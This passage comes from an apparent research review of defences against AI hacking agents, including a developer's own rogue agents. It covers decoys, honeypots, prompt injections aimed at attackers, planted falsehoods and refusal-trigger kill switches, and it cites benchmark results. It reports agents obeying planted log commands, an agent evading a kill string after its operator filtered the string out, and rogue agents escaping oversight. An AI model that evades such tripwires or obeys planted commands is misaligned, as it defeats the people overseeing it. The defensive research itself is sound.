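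Long inputs still impair models' performance on harder tasks. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and reports that they became significantly worse at learning patterns and tracking a changing situation as inputs grew. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on artificial tasks with the length fixed at 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic version, but scores fell sharply as the questions became more difficult.

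An agent exploring a network has to keep track of what it has tried and which passwords worked, so flooding its context could still cause mistakes. None of these studies repeats the PentestGPT experiment with its 60 distracting tasks. A current model would probably do much better than 20 percent at picking out an obviously good task, because such models now handle longer and harder inputs well.

More direct evidence comes from testing the old traps on new models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues adapted 13 of them for web applications, including a flood, a long list of fake vulnerabilities and a trail of nested folders. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 then attacked 15 applications with known critical vulnerabilities, making three attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application without traps, and in the same number with all 13 traps in place.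 Eight traps produced no visible reaction. The other five diverted the agent for one or two actions (two for the folder trail) before it resumed its attack.

This is strong evidence that the bait no longer works well, but weaker evidence about how a flood of text affects an agent that has read it. The bait was a note recommending the command that lists all writable files, and an agent that ignores the note never reads the listing. A rogue agent that runs into a huge log file during its work has no such choice, although its harness will probably truncate the file.

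Defenders can still exploit an agent's exploration by using a decoy that responds to what the agent does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues built a fake server that invents a new file or database record whenever an agent looks somewhere it hasn't looked before. The software records everything it has shown, so a password found in one file stays the same ten commands later. A small, four-billion-parameter model writes the new material, and ordinary code handles the rest. The agents could reach the server through a maintenance login advertised in web page comments and other places where attackers look.

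This decoy absorbed 49.9 percent of all the agents' tool calls. Once an agent entered it, 57.2 percent of the agent's remaining actions took place there. The agents compromised none of the real applications. Cowrie, an established honeypot with a fixed fake file system, absorbed 15.6 percent of the calls and left 19 of the 60 combinations open to attack. Even Rouxii, an attack program designed to recognise honeypots, spent 39.6 percent of its calls inside the growing decoy. The fixed traps failed because agents checked a clue once or twice and found nothing behind it, whereas the growing decoy always supplied something that fitted the clue.

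Compaction has made flooding the context less effective against some models, which should worry a developer who wants to use flooding as a tripwire more than it worries an attacker. Salle and colleagues set the OpenCode harness to summarise the context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 summaries per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, probably because their work was saved on disk and they could reread it. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers.

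The summaries left out rules. In one set of tasks, the first message gave the agent three rules: stay off the internet, don't copy the original program, and write its own version. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and the tenth about two. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer who floods its own agents triggers more summaries, which may drop the instruction that kept an agent off the internet. Rules in the system prompt are safer, because OpenCode adds that prompt to each fresh context.

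### Getting an alarm out of a delay

A delay gives a developer more time but doesn't raise an alarm by itself, and the traps differ considerably in what events they produce that a developer's software could detect. The right-hand column below lists honest activity that might produce the same events. The studies above didn't test the traps on honest agents.

| Trap | Event a developer can record | Honest activity that looks similar |
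|---|---|---|
| Very long listing | Larger prompts and slower steps | Searching any large project |
| Files that refer to one another in a circle | Repeated reads of the same decoy files | An agent stuck on a missing file |
| Deep chain of folders | Separate requests for level after level | A careful manual search |
| Growing decoy server | A login, followed by more commands | An engineer investigating an unknown server |

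Slow steps are the weakest sign, and the developer can't see them after a full escape. Loops are ambiguous too, because ordinary agents can also repeat the same calls endlessly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines such cases and notes that the usual safeguards, such as limits on retries and running time, may be missing or ineffective. Where those limits work, they also cap how long a maze can hold an agent.

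Visits to a decoy are much better evidence, and in *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) show how to grade them. They gave an application an extra web address that normal use never requires. They treat a first visit as possible curiosity, and continued probing with increasingly specific requests as a sign that the visitor is pursuing the bait.

Wang, Yu and Sun also found that a fixed fake response at the decoy address made the attacking agents use more tokens and time, but the agents still reached their real target in 44 of 48 runs, compared with 46 without it. Although the response failed to protect the application, a developer watching the address might still have been alerted, provided the agent visited it before finishing the job. Wang, Yu and Sun have not yet measured how often legitimate users would visit the address by accident. A developer's honest agents would probably do so more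 often than people, because they constantly explore unfamiliar systems.

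## Trust in what tools return

The growing decoy held agents because they believed the files they found in it. An agent learns about its surroundings almost entirely from tool output, so it has to trust some of that output. A defender can exploit that trust by planting text that the agent may obey as an order, or may accept as fact and act on in pursuit of its own goal.

### One sequence for instructions and data

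A well-built database program sends the command to look up a customer separately from the customer's name, so a name that resembles a command is still treated only as a name. A language model lacks this separation because it receives its instructions and all tool output as one sequence of tokens. In the original PentestGPT, a human operator ran each command and pasted the result into the next prompt, so text from an unknown server reached the model the same way as the operator's own words.

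Newer systems use markers and training to set tool output apart, but these give the model only a habit, which can fail. Training the model to ignore tool output wouldn't work either, because an agent that repairs servers has to use the error log to choose its next command. If the log shows a full disk, deleting old files may be the right move even though nobody ordered it.

A model that perfectly followed the rule never to take orders from tool output would ignore a planted order to log in to a certain server. But if it read a planted log entry recording an administrator's login from that server, it might conclude that the server was important and try to log in anyway. The entry contains no order, so the rule doesn't apply. The model would have to find out whether the entry was true, which is often hard from inside a network.

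### How readily models obey

Models differ widely in how readily they obey commands planted in what their tools return. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud services. Of the 42 logs and error reports, 32 contained a planted command, and the other ten held ordinary errors or records of finished repairs. Some planted commands were crude, with a header announcing a system override. Others resembled repair steps from a company manual and cited an invented document number. The harness gave each model every item five times and intercepted any command the model issued before it could do damage.

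| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the planted text | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
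| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often when the logs were harmless as when they contained planted text, so much of its dangerous behaviour was probably unrelated to the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4 percent of the trials with planted text and in none of the 50 without, so planted text can evidently influence a model that refuses to obey it. Shah identified dangerous commands by simple text patterns. The agents also had permission to run anything, and a more restricted agent would do less harm.

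Models' obedience depended on how the command was disguised. GPT-4o resisted one of the crude commands in all five trials but obeyed one with an invented manual number in all five. Of the 32 planted commands, Google's filter for injected text caught none and Microsoft's caught one, although both filters detected the same commands outside a log. Adding one line to the instructions, telling the model to report its findings and carry out no repairs, reduced obedience to below 2 percent for every model except Llama, which still obeyed 30 percent of the time.

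The agents in this benchmark were honest and read the logs to do a legitimate job. A developer who plants a command as a tripwire therefore can't assume that only a rogue agent will obey it. An honest agent that obeyed it would set off a false alarm, so the tripwire is informative only if honest agents never read the text.

### Mantis, step by step

Mantis, the system with the endless folders, deals with this problem by injecting text only after a visitor has broken into something. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese describe the following sequence:

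1. Mantis runs decoy services beside a machine's real ones. One is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a web login page that a visitor can bypass by typing database commands into the form. Both flaws are staples of hacking exercises, which models have probably met often in training.
2. The decoy's greeting can include a hidden hint that the service is vulnerable, which draws agents away from the real services.
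3. When a visitor exploits the flaw, the decoy notifies a program called the injection manager. This is the detection step, and it also gives some evidence of hostile intent.
4. The manager composes a text in two parts, a phrase that makes the model treat what follows as an instruction, and the instruction itself. Phrases congratulating the agent on its progress worked better than orders to ignore earlier instructions.
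5. The decoy adds this text to its next reply. Terminal codes or web page comments hide it from people.

In the passive mode, the instruction sends the agent to a second fake server with endless folders. In the active mode, it leads the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Models often recognised the command as malicious, so the researchers had to disguise it.

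Mantis was tested against three attack programs on three practice machines rated "very easy", with ten runs for each combination. Without Mantis, the attackers took over the machines in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95.4 percent. In the active mode, the file server decoy succeeded in 148 of 150 runs. The login page decoy succeeded somewhat less often, because an attacker that bungled its attack on the page sometimes moved on to a real service and never received the injected text.

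Easy machines are a demanding test of a decoy in one respect, because the agent may pursue the real flaw instead. But agents in 2024 could handle little beyond easy machines, and a stronger agent has more ways to succeed after it leaves a decoy.

A developer would benefit most from the third step. The alarm goes off when the agent breaks into the decoy, whether or not the model then obeys the injected instructions. The injection could still help identify the visitor. In the passive mode, Mantis invents a random username for the second server and reveals it only in the hidden text, so a login under that name is strong evidence that the visitor read something a person at an ordinary terminal would not see. The active mode would be less useful. Laws against breaking into other people's computers limit its use after an escape, and before an escape the agent runs on a machine the developer already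 controls.

In the Cambridge dissertation *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) placed injections earlier in the attack, in the greeting that a decoy server displays when someone connects by SSH (the standard service for remote logins). Heckel found them effective at halting attacks by agents he built on downloadable models and a leading closed one. An agent can read the greeting without breaking into anything, so this method reaches more intruders than Mantis does. It would also reach a developer's legitimate agent taking an inventory of the network.

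### Planted falsehoods

Only one of the 15 techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* requires an injection, while 11 rely on misinformation. The simplest example raises no alarm: Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted a claim that a machine had no vulnerabilities, and the agent reported finding none.

Other falsehoods lead an agent to do something the defender can record. After reading invented log entries about administrator logins from certain addresses, an agent tried to connect to those addresses, which could be decoys. Agents often followed a link in a fake email even when the link's address contained the words "this is a trap". Another false note said that a script would switch off the machine's security software, when the script actually raised an alarm.

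The fake script is more useful to a developer than an injected command because it appeals to the agent's own aims. An agent that wants to avoid monitoring has a reason to run the script, and most honest agents do not. But the researchers described the script in their note as a way to make software updates go more smoothly, so an honest agent struggling with an update might well try it. A developer would do better to leave out any legitimate reason for running it.

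Across all techniques and hiding places, the traps' average success rate ranged from 55 percent on GPT-4o to 68 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o was more vulnerable than Claude to techniques that tried to get agents to run untrusted code. It fell for them 75 percent of the time, while Claude declined to run the command 44 percent of the time. Where the researchers hid the text made little difference.

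They also calculated the chance that at least one of several traps catches an agent. If each of n traps works independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Their most balanced countermeasure, a vote among several trap detectors, reduced p to 14.19 percent, but ten traps would still catch the agent 78 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful, since an agent that recognises one trap may become warier of the next.

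The researchers expected injections to strengthen the other techniques, but adding an injected order to a falsehood generally lowered its success rate. The model or its provider often noticed the manipulation attempt and refused to continue. Injection helped in a few cases, such as planting false beliefs and changing the agent's objective. In a further test on GPT-4o with some of the best combinations, traps with an injection initially succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for traps without one. When the agent's prompt included a reminder to stick to its instructions, the rate fell to 56 percent with an injection and rose to 72 percent without one. The two averages cover slightly different techniques, but the results suggest that defences against injected orders do little to protect agents from false information.

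To test complete attacks, the researchers hid ten traps on each of 11 practice machines and ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against every machine three times with the traps and three times without. With the traps in place, the agent never found a way in, and its notes filled with false leads about vulnerabilities, passwords and web folders. The paper describes this as a 100 percent success rate, but the agent never gained access to four of the machines even without traps, so only the other seven allow a comparison. The success rate also measures only whether the attack stopped. The study doesn't report how many of the 33 runs with traps set off an alarm, which a developer would want to know.

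### A public honeypot

Those experiments took place on practice machines. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, looked for agents among real attackers. They put deliberately vulnerable SSH servers on the public internet at ten addresses in several countries and gave some of them tempting names.

The first test used an injection, placed in greetings, files and the output of common commands, to get the visitor to enter a meaningless command. In one version, the visitor also had to attach the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack script can't do this but a person can, so the second test measured how quickly the visitor responded. In the researchers' trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts were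 as fast as the agents, so speed helps identify agents only among visitors who have already passed the first test.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions, eight of which looked like they came from agents. One responded to the injection with a median delay of 1.7 seconds but never revealed its instructions. Another often paused for more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that it was a person following the text's instructions. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, whose latest month is December 2025, later showed 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen of these, from seven addresses, passed the injection test, and three passed both tests.

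That is roughly one possible agent in 1.2 million interactions. The figure can't show how many agents visited, because an agent that ignored the injection would have looked like any other attacker. *Say Shibboleth* notes that companies increasingly train models and build harnesses to ignore injections. The counts also end before 2026, when attackers began using ARTEX, an openly published program for running teams of attacking agents.

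The speed test is probably less reliable now too, because many current models reason at length before they act. The agent that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 22 seconds. It may have worked in bursts with long pauses between them, but at a steady pace it would have been too slow for the 1.7-second test and would have passed for a person.

### Decoys with a consistent story

Wang, Zhao and colleagues went through the agents' transcripts to find out why the 13 fixed traps had failed. The agents dropped five traps after one or two fruitless checks and ignored six because they had nothing to do with what the agents were trying at the time. The last two traps used odd characters, which the agents cleaned up before continuing with an attack that already worked.

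Before showing a new item, the growing decoy's software checks that it suits the agent's latest command, follows from something already visible and agrees with the existing record. To test how much this matters, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna write the decoy's contents with and without the software that keeps the record consistent. The attacking agent, running on MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, broke into one of 15 real applications with the record in place, four without it, and six with no defence at all. These numbers are small but fit the explanation from the transcripts.

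The agents' own claims of success show how often the decoy fooled them. Across the main experiment, agents submitted 724 claims that they had finished the job, and 648 of these (89.5 percent) rested on evidence from the decoy. The share was still 77.6 percent for Rouxii, the attack program that looks for honeypots. A developer could use an agent's report to detect a visit to a decoy, even if the decoy's own log has gone missing. If the report contains a value that exists only in the decoy, the agent, or another that passed it the value, must have been there.

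AgentTrap tries to obtain the attacker's API key, the secret code that gives an agent access to a paid model. After an agent has pursued the bait for a while, the fake service claims to need a key. Wang, Yu and Sun obtained one in 9 of 48 runs, all from two of the eight attack programs and all with DeepSeek models. Claude models refused the request, identifying it as an attempt to steal credentials. Another program, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox that had no access to the key. The full system also reduced successful attacks on the real application from 46 of 48 runs to 38. A captured key could point a developer to the exact account or session involved, but a careful developer would already keep keys out of its agents' reach, as Strix does.

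The decoys in both studies leave the real target open and rely on the agent preferring the bait. The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) instead forces suspected attackers away from the real target. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code, predicts up to ten places an attacker might target, and designs decoy pages and fake credentials. A router then monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

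On 40 applications with critical vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker compromised 26 without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 other applications, which were not used in the design, ARTEX compromised 15 without the defence and none with it. With the defence, ARTEX often broke into the copy instead, on 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20. On the 40 applications, the router typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds.

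That quick identification is what a developer would want from a tripwire, and it came mostly from attacks on the predicted weak points, with decoys as a backup. The experiment was limited because each attacker had only one run per application and the router always had correct information about which requests came from the attacker. Roh and colleagues also did not compare their decoys with simply blocking the same visitors. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes more generally that few studies compare deception with an equally hardened system that has no decoys.

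The two attackers, both instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, differed sharply in how often they accepted planted secrets. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in 20 of those cases it had no working attack. Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. ARTEX sometimes detected the deception by testing for consistency, for example when a page returned the same secret for every request. But in five reports it called one item a decoy and presented another planted value as real. Recognising one trap therefore doesn't always protect an agent from the next, which makes the assumption that traps are independent a little more plausible than it first appears.

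### Whether people believe the same lies

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that a skilled human tester would question inconsistencies and avoid an obvious trap. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese write that a person would see that exploring the endless folders is pointless. Both claims are plausible for the crudest lures, but neither study tested its claim on people.

Honeypots caught human intruders long before language models existed, so people believe some planted falsehoods. *Rouxii* (2026) describes the Tularosa study, an experiment with 130 professional attackers. Those who were merely told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even though they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. This is evidence about the effects of suspicion more than of belief, but it shows that expertise doesn't make decoys easy to spot. The forewarned agents in *Cloak, Honey,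 Trap* behaved similarly, avoiding nearly all the traps but also most of the harmless text.

*Honeyquest* (2024) allows a direct comparison of people and models. It showed 47 people parts of a web application (80 neutral, 23 risky and 71 deceptive) and measured which ones tempted them. Roh and colleagues cite a later version of the test for language models, by Prinos, Brush and Denton, in which models kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. Acting on a trap despite recognising it may be a more distinctive weakness of agents than gullibility.

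Even that weakness depends on the agent's instructions. Rouxii correctly identified openly available honeypots in 19 percent of cases without guidance and in 97 percent when its prompt listed the telltale signs. An agent's default trust therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave once someone tells it what to look for.

Obedience to planted orders is probably more specific to agents, though the slow visitor to Palisade's honeypot may have been a person who complied. The strongest evidence that a visitor is an agent comes from text that people can't see. Someone who logs in to a decoy account with an ordinary name has been fooled, but could be a curious employee. That explanation is much less likely if the account's name appeared only in hidden text.

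## Text that sets off an agent's own safety refusals

A refusal trigger is text that makes a model, or its provider's filter, stop responding, such as a question about biological weapons left in a password store. It is meant to end the agent's session, whereas hidden usernames and false log entries work only if the agent continues and acts on what it has read. The trigger can work even if the agent doesn't treat the text as true or follow it as an instruction. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports an experiment in which one such text stopped most attacks on a cloud account.

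### Where a refusal comes from

Training teaches a model to decline certain requests. When the model declines, it writes a sentence such as "I can't help with that" instead of a command. The harness then has nothing to run, and many harnesses end the job at that point. But the model may instead decline the planted question and return to its task.

The second source is a filter, a separate program that the provider runs on the model's input and output. A filter can cut off a response regardless of what the model was about to write. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* describes both methods as common among leading developers.

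According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, a refusal by the model reaches the harness as ordinary text, while a filter ends the response with a special code and can name a category, such as "cyber". After a filter refusal, the harness has to remove the offending text from the history or start afresh. Otherwise it sends the same text again with every request and the refusals continue, so one planted sentence can block the rest of the session.

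In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave several AI systems a malicious file that began with text about weapons. Whether they reported the malware depended heavily on the filter. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a filter blocked the answer when Cohen sent the file through Google's programming interface. Claude's filter blocked the answer however Cohen submitted the file. In the blocked cases, the model was visibly describing the malware correctly when the filter replaced its half-written answer with a refusal. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on a local computer read the file to the end and reported the malware.

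An engineer who opened a password store and found a question about weapons would be puzzled, perhaps alarmed, but would keep working. She knows that her employer didn't ask the question and that she doesn't have to answer it just because she read it. A model is less reliable at distinguishing text it finds from a request it has been given, and a filter may stop it even when it distinguishes them correctly.

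### Malware and login messages

Malware authors have used similar text to keep AI systems from analysing their programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt, a sample that told any AI reading it to ignore its previous instructions, so that the AI would declare the file harmless. The trick failed against the models Check Point tried.

The malware in Cohen's test, a version of a worm called Shai-Hulud, was meant to trigger a refusal instead. It spread through packages of code that programmers download, with the text about weapons placed before the harmful code. If an automated scanner treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the package gets through. Tom's Hardware reported the same method in a malware campaign called Hades, which used text about biological and nuclear weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026)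 quotes the security company Socket on the technique. Socket pointed out that ordinary pattern matching and tests of the program's behaviour still work.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used refusal triggers for defence a year before Tracebit, which believed it was the first to do so. They added a question about explosives to a server's login message, just below the usual line about the last visit, and the attacking agent replied that it could not assist. They also planted a polite note saying that nobody was allowed to run penetration tests on the machine, and the model responded, "Stop the attack. We are not authorized to continue."

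The polite note would not alarm an employee who found it. It also depends more on the model's judgement, because a filter has no reason to block a sentence about company rules. It might stop a developer's agent that has strayed beyond its task by mistake, but an agent that already knows it lacks permission would learn nothing new from it.

Adding an injected order weakened most of the traps in that study but strengthened this one, probably because an order to explain how to build a bomb resembles a user's request more closely than a stray question does.

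### Tracebit's experiment

Tracebit set up an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources to look like a company's production system. It left configuration errors that opened ten attack paths. One let an agent make itself an administrator by rewriting a permission policy, and another let it replace a small program's code and then trigger the program. Tracebit gave each agent access keys with few privileges and told it to act as a security tester, explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where it could.

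The researchers ran five models with and without a decoy, an entry in the account's password store whose value was a refusal trigger. Reading the decoy alerted the defender. The researchers didn't tell the agents about it. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and the other four models ran in OpenCode. The researchers scored 152 runs after discarding those that failed for unrelated reasons, such as an unavailable model.

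The researchers had to search for text that would trigger a refusal even in a long context. A model or filter can easily detect a question that makes up most of a short prompt, but an attacking agent has usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens before it reaches the decoy. A 40-token trigger is 0.1% of a 40,000-token history. Most of the strings that caused a refusal on their own failed under these conditions, so the researchers screened candidates on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account and used only the best in the full experiment.

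The researchers avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy is evidently willing to hack. Text about biological dangers worked best on Claude and Gemini. For the Chinese models, which the researchers accessed through Chinese providers, Chinese text that mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China worked best. Adding urgent warnings, fake code comments and punctuation that imitates the end of a document often made the triggers more effective, though the best additions varied by model.

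| Model | Outcome | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path completed | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path completed | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
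| All five | Any attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

The average number of attack paths completed per run fell from 1.53 to 0.16. Kimi was the least affected by the trigger and the least likely to become administrator without it. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Gemini took complete control and established persistent access in 60 percent of runs without the decoy, and in none with it.

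These effects are large, but the sample for each model is small. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition. An agent with a true success rate of 18 percent would still fail all 15 runs in about one experiment in 20, so Opus's zero successes don't prove that the trigger always works.

Tracebit also didn't test a decoy secret with harmless contents, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the text and how much from the decoy. A later experiment largely settles this, although its models and scoring were different. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), ordinary decoys were in the account from the start, and agents still reached at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs.

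The trigger was best at preventing the most serious attacks, because an agent usually had to explore widely before it could become administrator, and found the decoy on the way. Agents sometimes completed a smaller attack first, such as collecting credentials. Tracebit found that every run that completed an attack path also set off the decoy's alarm, but this doesn't establish that the alarm came first. Help Net Security reported the finding more broadly, as an alarm in every case.

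Tracebit sells decoys and has since offered customers refusal triggers as an option. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication. The company has published its triggers, so others can attempt a replication, but anyone who wants to filter the triggers out can also read them.

### When the agent belongs to the developer

Tracebit chose its triggers by how well they stopped agents that were doing routine maintenance, so an honest agent that reads one will probably stop. Tracebit suggests that a company choose triggers that affect other providers' models but not the ones it uses itself. A developer looking for a rogue agent among its own can't do this, because its honest and rogue agents run on the same model.

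The remaining safeguard is to put the text in a secret that an honest agent is unlikely to read. According to Tracebit, an attacker's agent tends to read every secret in the store, while an honest agent looking into a fault fetches only the one it needs. This is plausible, but Tracebit didn't measure it, and an honest agent asked to find expired passwords would also read every secret.

Employees may also find the text and be disturbed by a note about biological weapons on a company server. In early tests, Tracebit disguised the text in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits that people can't read at a glance. Models that recognised the encoding decoded the text, and it still stopped them in about 90 percent of cases.

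A developer that provides its own model can see the model's refusals, which an ordinary network owner cannot. The cloud account's log shows which login read the decoy, but if the agent stole that login, the log points to the login's owner. The filter's log could identify the session in which the agent read the decoy. A biology refusal during a session about server backups would be especially suspicious.

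A refusal by itself would be a poor alarm, particularly in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that when people defending computer systems asked models for help, the models refused 34.3 percent of requests about analysing malware and 43.8 percent of those about making a system more secure. Telling a model that it was authorised seemed to increase refusals. An honest agent cleaning up after an intrusion could easily set off an alarm that responded to every refusal.

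The harness may also hide the refusal or undo its effect. Anthropic warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so software that watches only for errors will miss them. It recommends that the harness automatically send a refused request to another Claude model, in which case the trigger stops the agent only if it works on that model too. Anthropic also suggests having the harness delete the offending text and continue, which gives the agent another chance to finish the job without the trigger in its history.

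### Anthropic's test string

The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave software developers a string of words and random-looking characters that made Claude's filter refuse every time. The string contained nothing dangerous, so developers could test whether their programs handled refusals properly without inventing a forbidden request.

Anyone else could use the string too. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, warned that hiding it in a document could end an automated audit before any checks ran. Ordinary forbidden topics are less reliable for this because their effect depends on context. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, noted that the string could also reveal whether a service was running on Claude, and linked to a report of its use in malware.

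In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string to stop an agent that had been writing articles, under the account name TomWikiAssist, without the approval that automated accounts need. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that the editor posted the string where the agent would read it, after the agent disclosed that it ran on Claude. The agent fell silent, and another editor blocked the account. Several days later, the agent reappeared on its own discussion page to answer a question. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent complained of harassment.

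According to *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, the session ended without an error message each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the discussion page. The first clue was a record of usage policy violations, which made it look as if the agent had done something wrong. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the old history and added a filter that replaced the string before the model read it. An AI-written blog is a doubtful source for these details, but a Wikipedia editor found evidence in the program's public code that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts.

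This was a real agent on a public website, so the case shows that a refusal trigger can work outside an experiment. It also shows that the person responsible learns little from a silent stop. The operator spent twelve hours looking for a fault before discovering that somebody had stopped the agent.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string's effect by May 2026, and the current guide no longer includes it. A developer could still build a similar secret string into its own filter. The string would be more predictable than a question about weapons and less alarming to employees, but it would work only while the agent's text passed through that filter.

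### Models without guardrails

The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed Tracebit's experiment in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (August 2026). He objected that the method "only works against agents that have guardrails", meaning trained refusals or filters, and predicted that more attackers would run models without guardrails on their own computers.

The objection is strong in the case of attackers, who can choose a model that rarely refuses or train the refusals out of one, as *Defensive Refusal Bias* also points out. Tracebit has not tested models altered in this way. In Cohen's experiment, the local copy of Qwen read the text about weapons and continued without refusing.

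Running a model locally removes the provider's filter but not necessarily the refusals trained into the weights. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested refusal triggers on Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model that its developer had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Tracebit's results don't separate filter blocks from the model's own refusals. Its illustration of a run on DeepSeek shows an error message about risky content, which appears to come from the provider's filter. If filters caused most of the stops, the same models might well keep going when run locally.

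The objection is weaker when the agent is the developer's own, because the developer decides which guardrails it starts with. If the agent gets rid of those guardrails, for instance by running a copy of its weights outside the developer's service, the objection is as strong as before.

One of Schneier's commenters replied that models without guardrails "might be even easier to subvert" with other kinds of planted text, which could get them to reveal their own secrets. Another suggested planting an order to email the attackers' identity and location to the FBI. The claim that such models can still be misled is separate from the claim that they are easier to mislead than others.

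Tracebit's October experiment supports the first claim. Tracebit tested nine deceptive traps on seven models in 773 runs, and excluded every run that ended in a refusal. One trap was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. Another gave the agent encrypted files that took a lot of work to decrypt. With all nine traps, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 in the account with only ordinary decoys. On four of the models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber), the fake report alone reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40.

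All of this happened without refusals, which suggests that an attacker would not escape the traps by removing a model's guardrails. Confirming this would require comparing guarded models with unguarded versions of themselves, which Tracebit didn't do. Tests by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues offer some indirect support. Injected orders often failed in those tests, partly because models refused them, and a model that never refuses would lack this protection. But an attacker who removes a model's training to avoid dangerous subjects may leave intact its separate training to ignore orders in tool output.

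The model's ability also matters. With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for Opus and 2 for GLM. More generally, Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

A third commenter, Celos, expected attackers to notice the stopped sessions, read their logs and add a filter. TomWikiAssist's operator had already done that. One fixed string is easy to remove, but recognising every mention of a forbidden subject is harder, and a filter strict enough to attempt it would also delete some text the agent needs. The decoy's alarm would work even against a perfect filter, because the cloud service records the access to the secret before the harness can filter the text.

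## Identifying an agent, or one's own model, from its behaviour and from planted marks

When an intruder sets off a decoy's alarm, the log may contain little more than a stolen login and a list of commands. The developer still has to find out whether the intruder was a person, someone else's AI agent or one of the developer's own agents. Someone else's agent is a network security problem, but if the agent was the developer's own, every other session running on the same weights is also suspect.

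Some clues to an agent's identity come from the existing behaviour of the model and its harness, such as how the model writes or how long the harness waits for a slow command. Others come from planted triggers, which are secret inputs that only the developer's model answers with a chosen response.

### A decoy that asks questions

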